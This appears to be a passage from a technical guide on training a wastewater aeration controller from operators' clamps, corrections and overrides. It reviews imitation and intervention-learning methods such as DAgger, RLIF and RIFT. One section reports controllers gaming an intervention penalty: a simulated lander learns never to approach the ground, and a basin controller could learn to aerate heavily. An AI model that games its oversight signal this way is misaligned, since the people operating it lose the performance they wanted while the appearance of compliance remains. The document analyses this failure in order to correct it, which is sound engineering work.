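Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the runs that C allows. Forbidding something operators never did reduces Z(C), which makes the recorded runs more probable. The best limit excludes the largest share of the behaviour the reward would predict, without excluding any recorded run. If that share is p, the limit multiplies the probability of N independent recorded runs by (1/(1 − p))ᴺ.

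Suppose the reward predicts that operators would go below 1.2 mg/L on 30% of quiet nights, but the log shows no such case in 20 nights. Adding a limit at 1.2 mg/L makes that record about 1,250 times more probable. If the reward also predicts setpoints above 2.8 mg/L on 1% of nights, and the log shows none, adding a limit there raises the probability by a factor of only 1.2, because such a setting would probably not appear in 20 nights anyway.

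These factors depend heavily on the assumed reward. If operators value ammonia at 250 euros per mg/L instead of 50, they have less reason to use low oxygen. The reward might then predict low oxygen on only 5% of nights, and the factor for the limit at 1.2 would drop from 1,250 to about 2.8. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, so methods generally assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints. On the basin, the engineer is trying to find the reward, so any inferred limit has to hold across the range of plausible prices.

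Without restriction, the method would forbid everything operators have never done. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one simple limit at a time and stop when the next one no longer explains much. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that subtracts a penalty for each additional forbidden state. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can still infer false limits. In a test with 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, it correctly found the obstacle but also marked three clear patches of floor as forbidden.

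The method also fails if the log contains a single violation. One approved test at 1.0 mg/L would stop it from finding a limit at 1.2 mg/L, so the engineer has to remove labelled tests first. The engineer should also remove nights on the fixed fallback setpoint, because nobody chose a setpoint on those nights and the absence of low values is therefore not evidence of a limit.

### What a clamp can mean

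A clamp records a limit but not the reason for it. For example, an operator might set a floor of 1.5 mg/L on the basin's oxygen setpoint. Lowering oxygen from 1.5 to 1.2 mg/L would save 12 euros a day and add 0.3 mg/L of ammonia, so it would break even if each mg/L of ammonia cost 40 euros a day. An operator who put that cost at 100, 200 or 2,000 euros would set the floor to keep ammonia down. One who put it at 30 euros would prefer 1.2 mg/L, but might set the same floor only because a worn blower vibrates at low flow.

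The earlier choices imply that the price is above 50, so ammonia alone is enough to explain this floor, though the blower could also be a reason for it. To tell the explanations apart, the engineer needs to know when the clamp changes.

| Reason for the floor | Evidence that would support it | How the controller should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety or legal limit | A written procedure or permit; the same value for every crew, season and load | Fixed limit, enforced outside the learning software |
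| Worn pump or blower | Start date close to a maintenance report; operators lift it when the spare is running | Limit on that machine's flow, removed after the repair |
| Quality target | Operators raise it under heavy load and lower it on quiet days | Price on ammonia in the reward, in place of the clamp |
| Problem fixed years ago | No change through repairs and new equipment; nobody on shift can explain it | Supervised trial below the floor, then removal |

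How long a clamp has been in force is weak evidence of what operators want. A clamp left on for a week appears in 2,016 five-minute rows of data, but reflects only one decision by the operator. Jeon and colleagues describe how a robot could infer people's preferences from the state in which they left a room. For example, an untouched carpet suggests that they avoided walking on it. An old clamp is similar evidence that somebody once wanted the limit, but that person may have retired, and the pump it protected may have been taken out of service.

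What a clamp enforces can also change while its value stays the same. At one of the sites where BCOOLER controlled building cooling, the chillers' temperature sensors read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The supply water had to stay at or below 45°F, and a chiller set to 45°F delivered water at 43°F. BCOOLER learned that it could save energy by setting the chiller to 47°F and still meet the limit. A 45°F clamp on the chiller setpoint would have prevented that saving even though the limit didn't require it. If the sensors were recalibrated, however, a setting of 47°F would break the limit. The engineer should therefore record which measurement a clamp is meant to limit.

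### BCOOLER's 83 constraints

Luo and colleagues, who developed BCOOLER, tried to get the limits by asking for them. Many discussions with Trane and the facility managers produced 59 constraints on the controller's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. The managers could easily recognise a violation in a particular situation, but they found it very hard to list all the rules in advance. They had never needed to express them so precisely.

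The building could tolerate small violations of some limits, but Luo and colleagues also found it very hard to get specific penalty values for those violations. They therefore treated these limits as strict and adjusted them by hand where that worked badly.

Several of the stated limits turned out to be wrong. Besides the conflicts that had left BCOOLER with no permitted action, some limits were so tight that the old rule-based controller violated them too. The developers regularly compared the two controllers' decisions and several times found the old one taking an action that BCOOLER would have chosen but was not allowed to take. They worked with Trane to relax those limits.

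An engineer on the basin could do the same check using records from the fixed-setpoint period and from earlier operators. If the plant often ran at 1.3 mg/L before the floor of 1.5 appeared, and ammonia stayed low under similar loads, habit is not a good enough reason to keep the floor.

Some of BCOOLER's limits would have been hard to infer from the log. One temperature limit was a nested formula that combined live measurements with values the managers could change. A method that looks for a single fixed threshold would find only a rough average of such a rule, too strict on some days and too loose on others.

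### Confirming a limit before the controller uses it

The managers' difficulty suggests checking an inferred limit by asking operators to judge specific cases instead of asking them for rules. An engineer could check a suspected floor of 1.2 mg/L at night as follows.

1. Write down the limit, the conditions in which it seems to apply, and the evidence. Here that would be 20 quiet nights with no setpoint below 1.2, when the model expected about six.
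2. Search for counterexamples, including years before the learned controller and hours under the fallback.
3. Show several operators, separately, a set of past situations with proposed setpoints on both sides of 1.2. Don't reveal the suspected limit. Ask whether they would let each proposal run, and why.
4. Ask what would make the limit unnecessary, such as a repair, a new probe or warmer weather.
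5. Add the limit to the existing ones and check, over a year of recorded conditions, that the controller always has at least one permitted action.
6. Run the controller on recorded data with and without the limit, to see how often it matters and what it costs.
7. Have the person responsible for the process approve or reject it. An approved limit goes into the control system with an owner, a reason and a review date.

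Hiding the number in the third step matters because people tend to agree with a plausible suggestion. If the engineer asks whether oxygen should stay above 1.2 at night, most operators will probably say yes, as they would have for 1.1 or 1.4.

If the suspected danger is serious, an operator can enter the limit as an ordinary clamp with an expiry date while the checks continue. An unnecessary clamp does less harm than a missing one, so removing a clamp should require stronger evidence than adding one.

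Operators sometimes disagree, and averaging their answers can produce a rule that none of them supports. For example, a price limit of 135 euros, halfway between the day shift's limit and the night shift's, conflicts with both shifts' choices.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, propose a way to separate such differences from limits that everyone shares. Their algorithm sorts recorded runs into groups with different preferences, and accepts a limit only if it helps explain the runs of all the groups together. They tested it on a simulated grid where one kind of traveller preferred grass, another preferred rocks, and water was off limits to both. The algorithm recovered both preferences and identified water as off limits, but it also wrongly marked some harmless squares that neither kind had visited as off limits.

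Treating the two kinds of traveller as one gave an error of 0.027 in the inferred limits, compared with 0.023 when they were grouped separately. This difference is well within the variation between runs, so the test gives little evidence that grouping improves the search for limits, although it helps to describe the preferences. The engineer also has to choose the number of groups in advance, and the method can't represent a limit that operators occasionally break, so it would exclude many quality targets.

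With a handful of operators, asking them why they differ is simpler. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether a blower vibrates at low flow, a measurement can settle it. If they work in different conditions, both may be right. A night shift with one person on site has good reason to keep a larger margin than a day shift with four, and the controller can use a different floor for each shift.

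The remaining difference is one of values, such as how much to spend on staying further below the legal limit. Jeon and colleagues describe the fair combination of several people's preferences as an open problem, and no algorithm should settle this difference by counting which shift made more overrides. The plant manager should decide how much to spend, because the utility pays for both the energy and any violation. Until the manager decides, the controller should keep to the stricter floor.

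## Learning from the corrective actions operators take

When an operator replaces the controller's 1.1 mg/L with 2.2 on the aeration basin, the simplest thing the controller can learn is to propose 2.2 next time. Engineers call this imitation learning, or behavioural cloning in its most basic form. It needs no reward function, which helps where nobody has agreed how heavily to penalise ammonia. But a controller that copies operators also copies their mistakes, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that corrections contain many of them. Most of those experiments used robot arms, so an engineer has to work out which results would hold in a plant.

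### Why copying old records is not enough

A cloned controller trains on states that the expert's actions produced. Once it runs the plant, its errors lead to states missing from its training data, where it makes more errors. If operators have always kept a basin's ammonia below 1.5 mg/L, their records don't show what to do at 3 mg/L.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a clone that errs with probability ε per step in the expert's states can make as many as T²ε errors over T steps. Three hours on the basin is 36 steps. With a 1% error rate, the clone would make 0.36 errors on average if its errors never led to states the expert hadn't visited, but up to 13 in the worst case.

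Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the expert's answers in the states that the learner reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's records.
2. Run that policy, with the expert's actions mixed in some of the time if necessary.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in every state the run visited.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain and repeat.

With enough rounds, the extra cost grows roughly as uTε instead of T²ε, where ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. On the basin, u is usually small because one wrong setpoint lasts only five minutes.

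### Letting the operator choose when to take over

DAgger's third step is awkward when the expert is driving a car. If the car ignores the driver's steering, the driver gets no feedback and steers less well. If control switches at random between person and machine, the steering seems to lag. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, therefore let the person decide when to take over and when to hand back:

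1. Train a first policy by cloning.
2. Run it while the expert watches.
3. When the expert judges a state unsafe, they take over and keep sole control until the car is safe again.
4. Store the expert's actions from those periods only.
5. Retrain on everything collected so far and repeat.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated obstacles. In about 5,000 samples of driving, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the policy trained by plain cloning had one collision and left the road six times. They caution that this was too little driving for firm conclusions.

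They also measured the learner's "doubt", which is the disagreement among several neural networks trained on the same data. They set a threshold based on the level of doubt at recent takeovers. In simulation, the policy collided about 12 times as often when it started with doubt above the threshold as when it started with doubt below it. They suggest using doubt to decide when a more conservative controller should take over. On the basin, high doubt could trigger the fallback.

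HG-DAgger treats the expert's action as the correct answer, so it works well only if corrections are close to optimal. It also needs an expert who can quickly recognise danger and react, and Kelly and colleagues rule out using it without one. This requirement is a serious obstacle on the basin, where ammonia may rise two hours after the setpoint that caused it.

The original DAgger may suit a slow plant better than a car. An engineer could show an operator 20 states from the previous day and ask what setpoint they would have chosen in each. The operator would have minutes to answer and could look at the trends first. But they would still answer from a screen, without the feel for the process that comes from running it.

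### Learning from the hours without an override

HG-DAgger ignores every step at which the expert left the learner alone. On the basin, that could be 99% of the log. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, use those steps too. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, assumes that an action the expert allows is good enough, and that a takeover means the learner had reached a bad state, chosen a bad action, or both. In simplified form, it looks for a value function that satisfies

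Q(s,a) ≥ B for actions the expert allowed

Q(s,a) < B for actions just before a takeover

Q(s,a_expert) ≥ Q(s,a′) for every alternative a′ during a takeover

where B is the lowest acceptable value. In a driving task, the learner picked up collision avoidance from a few hundred samples of expert control, about one minute's worth.

According to *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), Sirius, a system for robots that keep learning after deployment, gives zero weight to a fixed number of machine actions before each takeover when it learns by imitating the recorded data. The learner then neither copies those actions nor learns that they were bad. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) describes an earlier robot method that instead gives extra weight to the corrections, on the theory that people step in at the hardest parts of a task.

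A fixed window is hard to choose for the basin. A 30-minute window would miss a low setpoint from three hours earlier, while a three-hour window would also discard sensible proposals, such as those made before the dairy's phone call. With 25 overrides a year, the longer window would remove at most 900 of about 105,000 rows, but many of those would come from periods of rising load, for which examples are scarce.

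MILE (model-based intervention learning), which Korkmaz and Bıyık published in 2025, estimates how likely a person was to intervene. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, describe it as a probit model that accounts for what the person would have done and what they expect the robot to do. A simple model of this kind is

P(override) = Φ((g − c)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, g is the benefit the operator expects from stepping in, c is the effort, and σ allows for inconsistency. Suppose an override would be worth 80 euros. With c at 40 and σ at 20, the operator steps in 98% of the time, so leaving the controller alone is strong evidence that they saw no such benefit. On a busy night shift with c at 100, they step in only 16% of the time, and inaction means very little.

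The model still assumes that the operator was watching. An engineer who wants to treat inaction as approval should count only the periods when somebody had the controller's screen open, and even that overstates approval, because the screen can be open when nobody is looking at it.

### Mixing human and machine experience

The methods above learn mainly by imitation. HIL-SERL, a system for training robots on real hardware, uses reinforcement learning, so it can evaluate a correction by what happened next. It stores every step, including those under human control, in an online replay buffer that it samples from during training. It also copies the corrections into a second buffer that starts with human demonstrations, and half of each training batch comes from each buffer. Because the update is off-policy, it can learn the value of each executed action whether the human or the policy chose it.

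Equal sampling keeps rare corrections from getting lost among the machine rows, but in a plant it can give them too much weight. Suppose the basin's log for a year contains 25 overrides of 42 steps each. If those 1,050 rows were the whole human buffer, the learner would draw each of them about 100 times as often as a machine row. Half its training would come from just 25 overrides, so an error in one of them would count heavily.

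HIL-SERL also relied on frequent human intervention. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five robot tasks and reported a human intervention rate that averaged 54% and reached 77% in towel folding. Plant operators who had to intervene that often would switch the controller off.

A plant that already has a good conventional controller can give the learner a smaller job. Iavorskaia and colleagues freeze an existing policy and train a second one to add corrections to it. During a takeover, the target is

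correction = human action − base policy's action

If the basin's old ammonia loop would have set 1.6 mg/L and the operator enters 2.2, the training target for the learned correction is +0.6. The correction starts at zero, so the plant initially behaves exactly as before, and engineers can clamp it to, say, ±0.3 to limit the damage if it is wrong.

On a cable-routing task with two cameras, this raised success from 46% for the base policy to 88%, while HIL-SERL never completed the task. Without the term for copying human corrections, success on a simple insertion task fell from 100% to 20%.

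### How good corrections are

In a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, eight people familiar with remote control of robots supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The 24 runs included about 40,000 steps under human control. To score the corrections, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its value function to compare actions.

The human action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The robot needed an estimated 3.16 times as many steps to finish after a corrective action as after the best action. For actions in ordinary demonstrations, the ratio was 1.91. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than it had started.

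These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a plant. Participants steered the arm with a 3D mouse while watching two camera views, so some of the errors came from clumsy handling, which doesn't affect an operator who types in a value such as 2.2. The reference value function may also have underrated good strategies that its own policy never used. But operators can misjudge a process as easily as participants misjudged a grasp, and a plant has no near-perfect reference policy to reveal their errors.

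In the same study, the robot's current action was about as good just before a person took over as at other times, but its progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed. A model based on stalled progress identified 61% of takeovers in new data, against 45% for one based on the quality of the current action. But only 17.5% of the takeovers the stalled-progress model predicted happened, so it leaves much of the timing unexplained.

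Operators who watch trends probably behave similarly. Someone who raises the oxygen at 14:05 may be reacting to an hour in which ammonia failed to fall, and the 14:00 proposal may be no worse than the dozen before it. A learner that attributes the correction only to the last step would not account for this, so its inputs should include the recent trend as well as the current readings.

Poor corrections most harm the methods that copy them. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, compared several methods on eight tasks with real robot arms. HG-DAgger did best in the first ten minutes, but its success rate at hanging a decorative knot on a small hook fell to 40% as more imperfect corrections entered the data. Their method, SiLRI, reached 100% after an hour.

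SiLRI copies people closely where they act consistently and relies more on reward where they don't. It aims to keep

|π(s) − β(s)| ≤ κ·σ(s)

where π(s) is the controller's action, β(s) is the average human action in that state, σ(s) is the spread of human actions, and κ sets how strict the rule is. If operators facing a certain load always choose between 2.0 and 2.2 mg/L, the controller has to stay close to that range. If they choose anything from 1.5 to 3.0, it has more freedom.

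Zhao and colleagues also trained both methods with a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps to push a block into place, and an unskilled one, who needed 125. SiLRI succeeded about 74% of the time. HG-DAgger averaged 63%, but the lower end of its confidence range dropped to 40%. With one training run per operator, these results are a useful warning about operator skill but not a reliable measure of how much it matters.

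Even a good correction can go on too long. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) compared takeovers started and ended by a person with those started and ended by software, on seven two-armed robot tasks. After two rounds of retraining, each policy ran 25 times per task without help.

| Training data | Average success | Extra time under human control, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 30.9% | none |
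| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| Takeovers timed by a person | 68.6% | 180 s |
| Takeovers timed by software | 80.0% | 123 s |

Tang and Zhi's explanation is that people often kept control after the robot had recovered, which filled the data with states the policy could already handle. They didn't test this separately, and the software also chose when takeovers began, so better-timed starts may account for some of the gain. On two of the seven tasks, human timing gave slightly better results.

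The basin's override no. 318 lasted from 14:05 to 17:35, or 42 rows of data. If the dairy's load had passed by 16:30, the last 13 rows would show 2.2 mg/L in conditions where 1.2 might have been enough. A cloned controller would learn to aerate heavily after every load. The operator may have had good reason to wait, so the training data should be trimmed, and the operator should still decide when to hand back control.

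Trimming the rows after the controller's proposals agree with the operator would remove nothing here, because the controller kept proposing 1.0 to 1.3 throughout. Tang and Zhi found the same weakness in LazyDAgger, an older method that returns control when person and policy agree. In ten trials with a displaced box, LazyDAgger never returned control correctly after a takeover. Their software instead checks whether both the situation and the proposed action resemble those in successful past runs. For the basin, the equivalent check would look for when the load and ammonia were back in a range where proposals near 1.2 had previously turned out well.

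### Using corrections as hints

Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, Q-OIL, treats a correction as a suggestion about what to try. It gives each step under human control a small bonus, which makes the learner more likely to explore similar actions, and it still learns from the real reward whether they work. As takeovers become rare, the bonus loses its influence. (The opposite approach, in *RLIF* (2023), penalises the actions that led to a takeover.)

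If a bonus spreads to earlier steps, the controller can learn to favour proposals that operators override. With a bonus of 1 euro per step and γ at 0.99, the 42 steps of override no. 318 would add about 34 euros to the value of the proposal just before it.

Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions. One learns only from the real reward. The other adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of the next state from the first, so the bonus never adds to the value of the step before the takeover. On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50% higher than that of the alternatives, with almost 30% less human effort. A single person supervised that training, so the result is weak evidence about differences between operators.

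### What carries over to a plant

In the most industrial of these tests, *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot arm to insert electrical connectors with 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance. Fixed routines handled the approach and alignment, and the learner controlled only the final insertion, within limits on contact force. Similarly, the basin's PID loop and clamps limit what the learner can do.

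Each method had three hours of training in each of two runs, followed by 20 unaided attempts. SHaRe-RL succeeded every time and took 3.5 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 for a human expert. A version similar to HG-DAgger succeeded 80% of the time and took 7.4 seconds. People tended to align one axis at a time, and this version learned to do the same by imitating them, while SHaRe-RL learned to align several at once. Although SHaRe-RL became faster than the expert, it still benefited from human corrections during training. Without them, its success rate fell to 45%.

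The learner could improve on its teacher because it had many tries. Each attempt lasted at most nine seconds, so three hours allowed hundreds. The basin may get 20 storms a year, each lasting hours. Each round of training for the car in HG-DAgger added about 2,000 expert actions. At 42 rows per override and 25 overrides a year, the basin would need almost two years to collect 2,000 rows, and they would contain far fewer separate decisions.

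Some of the robot researchers' advice would be unsafe in a plant. Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in at every small mistake slowed learning, so under their written procedure the operator lets the robot fail after a severe deviation and intervenes earlier only if the same failure recurs. A robot can try again after missing a hook, but once a basin breaches its ammonia limit, the river is already polluted. Plant operators could tolerate harmless inefficiency, such as a setpoint that wastes some energy, and still step in early when ammonia is rising.

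Different shifts can respond differently to the same state. If the day shift enters 1.8 mg/L and the night shift 2.6, a cloned controller without shift as an input will tend towards 2.2, which neither shift chose. SiLRI would treat the disagreement as uncertainty and use the reward to choose the value. But shifts can agree and still be wrong. If a written procedure requires every crew to enter 3.0 during an ammonia alarm, the entries won't vary, and SiLRI will follow the procedure most closely where it may be most wasteful.

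Emergency moves of this kind are the hardest corrections to use. Suppose 2.2 mg/L of oxygen would have been enough, but the operator sensibly entered 3.0 to be safe. HG-DAgger would copy 3.0. Off-policy reinforcement learning can learn that 3.0 was safe and expensive, but not that 2.2 would have been enough. The log does show that the operator wanted more oxygen than the controller proposed. An engineer can train the controller on the direction of the correction alone and find the right amount later, through supervised trials at 2.6 and then 2.2 under similar loads.

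The process-plant examples so far don't learn directly from operators' corrections to a learned controller. Seo and colleagues' refinery controller learned from operators' ordinary manual control, and RLCore's RLTune doesn't learn directly from manual takeovers.

The methods need different records and fail in different ways:

| Method | What the log must contain | What it assumes about operators | How it could fail on the basin |
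|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | States the controller reached, with operators' answers for each | They can name the right setpoint without running the plant | Answers given at a desk differ from what operators would do on shift |
| HG-DAgger | States and executed actions during takeovers | They step in promptly and act almost optimally | Copies costly emergency settings and takeovers that ran too long |
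| Expert Intervention Learning | The same, plus every proposal that ran without an override | They watch constantly and accept only good actions | Counts unwatched night hours as approval |
| Sirius | The same, with exact takeover times | Trouble starts within a fixed period before they step in | Keeps the low setpoint that caused the problem three hours earlier |
| MILE | Steps with and without overrides, and what operators could see | They weigh benefit against effort in a stable way | Mistakes a busy shift for a satisfied one |
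| HIL-SERL | States, executed actions and rewards, with the source of each action | They help often; some errors are tolerable | A few overrides dominate training, and there are too few trials |
| Res-HIL | The same, plus the base controller's output | Their actions are good targets for correcting the base controller | Old corrections become wrong when someone retunes the base controller |
| SiLRI | The same as HIL-SERL, with enough corrections to estimate their spread | They are most reliable where they are most consistent | Preserves a wasteful habit that every shift shares |
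| Q-OIL | The same as HIL-SERL | Their corrections are worth exploring, even if flawed | Gives a bonus to practice sessions and responses to bad sensors |

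## Using each override as a penalty

When an operator overrides a setpoint of 1.1 mg/L on the aeration basin, the controller can learn from the override even if the operator's replacement was a poor choice. Reinforcement learning from intervention feedback (RLIF), a method from 2023, bases its reward only on when people intervene. It assigns a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, then applies ordinary off-policy reinforcement learning to the whole record, including the steps under human control. The controller learns to act so that people intervene less often, and nobody has to define a reward for the task itself.

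*RLIF* treats each override as a penalty because noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has correctly noticed a problem, but a car that copies the driver learns only to brake hard. If the car is instead penalized for the intervention, it can learn to avoid the situation. Similarly, an operator may be right to override the controller during an alarm but enter 3.0 mg/L when 2.2 would have been enough.

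In simulated tests with a robot hand and two walking machines, RLIF scored on average two to three times as high as the best variants of DAgger, which copy the expert's corrections. Most of that advantage came from tests with weak experts. RLIF scored two to five times as high as the best DAgger variant with the least skilled simulated expert for each task, but between 3% lower and 26% higher with the most skilled. A person also supervised a real robot arm as it learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance, and after 20 minutes the arm succeeded in every test.

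### When operators step in

RLIF can learn from poor corrections, but they must be well timed. The simulated experts had a 95% chance of stepping in when their own action scored clearly higher than the learner's on a reference value function, and a 5% chance otherwise. When they stepped in at random instead, average success with the robot hand fell from 78% to 35%. Timing interventions with a reference value function learned from a bad controller's data also hurt performance, lowering the score from 103 to 34 with the weakest expert on a two-legged walker.

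The theory behind the method separates the two skills. Under its assumptions, the learned controller falls short of the best possible one by at most

min(shortfall of the person's judgement, shortfall of the person's control) + δε/(1 − γ)

Here δ is how much worse an action can be before the person steps in, and ε is how often the learned controller's action differs from the person's. A person with good judgement can therefore train a controller that outperforms them. The last term is the loss from small faults that the person lets pass, which count a hundredfold when γ is 0.99.

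Real people may not time their interventions in this way. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people react more to a period of stalled progress than to a single bad action. They also had four participants supervise six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn within the steps allowed. It might have succeeded with more training, and four participants is a small group, but their timing is probably a better guide to the basin's operators than that of the simulated experts.

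### Many ways to avoid an override

Even perfectly timed overrides may not contain enough information. They rule out certain behaviour without specifying what the controller should do instead. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, write a controller's override rate as

I(d) = E[φ(s,a)], with s and a drawn from d

where φ(s,a) is the probability that the supervisor steps in when the controller takes action a in state s. The distribution d describes how much of its time the controller spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less.

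Suppose the basin's operators override a setpoint only when it is below 1.2 mg/L and load is high. Then φ is zero in all other cases. A controller that always outputs 3.0 mg/L has an override rate of zero, as does one that always outputs 2.0 and one that outputs 0.9 on quiet nights and 2.5 under high load. The penalty is the same for all three, so it doesn't steer training toward the third, although only the third saves much energy.

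The geometry in the paper's title generalises this example. The possible distributions d form a many-sided solid, and because I is a linear function of d, it reaches its minimum on a corner, an edge or a whole flat face. If the supervisor steps in at every departure from the best action, I is lowest at a single corner, and avoiding overrides is the same as doing the task well. If the supervisor blocks only one specific mistake, I is lowest across a huge face that contains many useless controllers. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for choosing a point on that face always works, because for any choice there is some task at which another point would do better.

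The problem appeared in tests with a simulated lunar lander. The supervisor stepped in when the craft descended too fast near the ground, and RLIF learned to avoid these interventions by never approaching the ground. On a simulated running robot, RLIF learned to bounce up and down while moving forward slowly.

The equivalent on the basin is a controller that always aerates heavily. Ammonia stays low and operators rarely object, but the utility pays for all the blower energy the controller was supposed to save.

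### Staying close to a controller that already works

Pronovost and colleagues' remedy, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy π₀ that already does the task reasonably well. It looks for the policy π that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ·(−φ(sₜ,aₜ) − ω·KL(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)))]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the old policy's, and ω sets how much that distance matters. Among policies that avoid overrides about equally well, the KL term favours the one most like π₀. The best policy under this objective never has a higher override rate than π₀, but it may do worse on energy or any other goal.

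In the experiments, the KL term was in effect a penalty on the squared distance between the new controller's action and the old one's. Actions were scaled to run from −1 to 1, and a typical weight penalized a difference of one unit by 0.2 of an override per step. On the basin's range of 0.8 to 3.0 mg/L, one unit is 1.1 mg/L. If the old ammonia loop would set 1.6 mg/L and the new controller proposes 2.7 mg/L, five such steps add up to the same penalty as one override.

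Pronovost and colleagues compared the two methods with late and unreliable supervisors. The table gives the share of simulated runs that succeeded.

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in at once | 62% | 99% |
| Steps in 20 steps late | 35% | 99% |
| Steps in 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for an override | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
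| Steps in needlessly in 80% of good runs | 47% | 92% |
| Steps in needlessly in 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

A missed override only weakens the penalty, but a needless one does more damage because it ends the run, so the learner gets no data on what would have followed. RIFT also did better when supervisors tolerated large faults. RLIF needed a strict supervisor to do well, while RIFT usually improved on the prior policy whether the supervisor was strict or tolerant.

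RIFT relies on the prior policy for information that the overrides lack. To test this, Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior policy only to avoid overrides. It succeeded in nearly half its runs, and RIFT barely changed that rate. For the basin, the old ammonia loop would be a useful prior because it already varies the oxygen with the load. The fallback's constant 2.0 mg/L would be a poor one because staying close to it saves little energy.

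The supervisors in these tests were all programs that missed overrides at random, so the table gives little information about the errors of human supervisors, who miss overrides in patterns. For example, if the night shift is busy and seldom looks at the screen, a controller with the time of day as an input can learn that low setpoints at night carry almost no penalty.

### Keeping the cost of energy in the reward

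The basin has a simpler source of the missing information, which is its electricity meter. The engineer can keep the ordinary reward and subtract the override penalty from it:

reward = −(energy cost) − (ammonia penalty) − λ·(1 if an override begins, otherwise 0)

Lin and colleagues use a similar objective for robots, which combines the task reward with a weighted penalty for each step at which a person intervenes. On the basin, one penalty per override is fairer because operators decide how long to keep control. Override no. 318 then counts as one objection instead of 42, and a week-long clamp also counts once.

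The invented figures below compare four controllers over a year. The ammonia penalty is zero throughout, on the assumption that operators step in before every breach and that the extra air they add always prevents it. Energy costs include this extra air.

| Controller | Energy cost | Overrides | Total, λ = €50 | Total, λ = €500 | Total, λ = €2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3.0 mg/L | €95,000 | 5 | €95,250 | €97,500 | €105,000 |
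| Varies with load, wide margin | €70,000 | 25 | €71,250 | €82,500 | €120,000 |
| Varies with load, thin margin | €64,000 | 85 | €68,250 | €106,500 | €234,000 |
| Always 0.8 mg/L | €58,000 | 385 | €77,250 | €250,500 | €828,000 |

If the reward includes only the override penalty, the best controller always requests 3.0 mg/L. With only energy and ammonia in the reward, the best controller always requests 0.8 mg/L, because operators prevent every breach and the reward therefore never includes a penalty for one. The strongest argument for including some override penalty is that it stands in for the ammonia penalties that operators prevented.

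Between those extremes, the controller with the lowest total depends on λ. It is the constant 0.8 up to 20 euros per override, the thin margin from 20 to 100, the wide margin from 100 to 1,250, and the constant 3.0 above that. An engineer who sets a very high penalty to be safe therefore gets the constant 3.0, the same wasteful controller that results from leaving energy out.

The engineer can estimate λ from what an override is worth. Suppose 60% of the overridden proposals would have led to a breach, a breach costs the utility 750 euros, and each override takes 50 euros of an operator's time. Then

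λ = 0.6 × 750 + 50 = 500 euros

The 60% is hard to estimate because the override prevents us from seeing what would have happened without it, but the choice isn't very sensitive to that figure here. At 30%, λ would be 275 euros and the wide margin would still be the better choice. If a breach happens despite the override, the ammonia penalty already covers it, so λ should include only the operator's time.

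Iavorskaia and colleagues similarly set their robot's penalty in proportion to the task reward, so that avoiding takeovers couldn't outweigh success. They also applied it only to the first few takeovers in each attempt. A similar cap would suit a storm in which the basin's operator makes six adjustments in an hour for the same reason.

### Blame when the operator reacts late

The step just before an override may be the wrong one to penalise. Suppose a load reaches the basin at 13:00 and the controller keeps proposing 0.9 mg/L until 13:30. At 13:35 it raises its proposal to 2.0. Ammonia keeps climbing because the basin responds slowly, and at 14:05 an operator enters 3.0. RLIF would assign the −1 to the 14:00 proposal of 2.0, which was a sensible response to the earlier mistake of staying at 0.9.

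In principle, the value function corrects this. Once the learner finds that the 14:00 state often ends in an override, it lowers the value of the 13:00 choice that led there. But this takes many examples, and the basin has about 25 overrides a year. RLIF's collapse with a late supervisor shows that the correction can fail badly even in a simulator with plenty of data.

Iavorskaia and colleagues spread the penalty over the I steps before each takeover, with less for earlier steps:

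new reward at step t − i = old reward − λ₀·ρⁱ, for i = 0, 1, …, I − 1

Here t is the last step before the takeover. With ρ at 0.9 and a window of 12 steps, or one hour, a penalty of 500 euros puts about 70 euros on the last step and 22 on the first. This split is reasonable if blame fades with distance from the takeover. In the example it doesn't, and the six proposals of 2.0 would receive 65% of the penalty.

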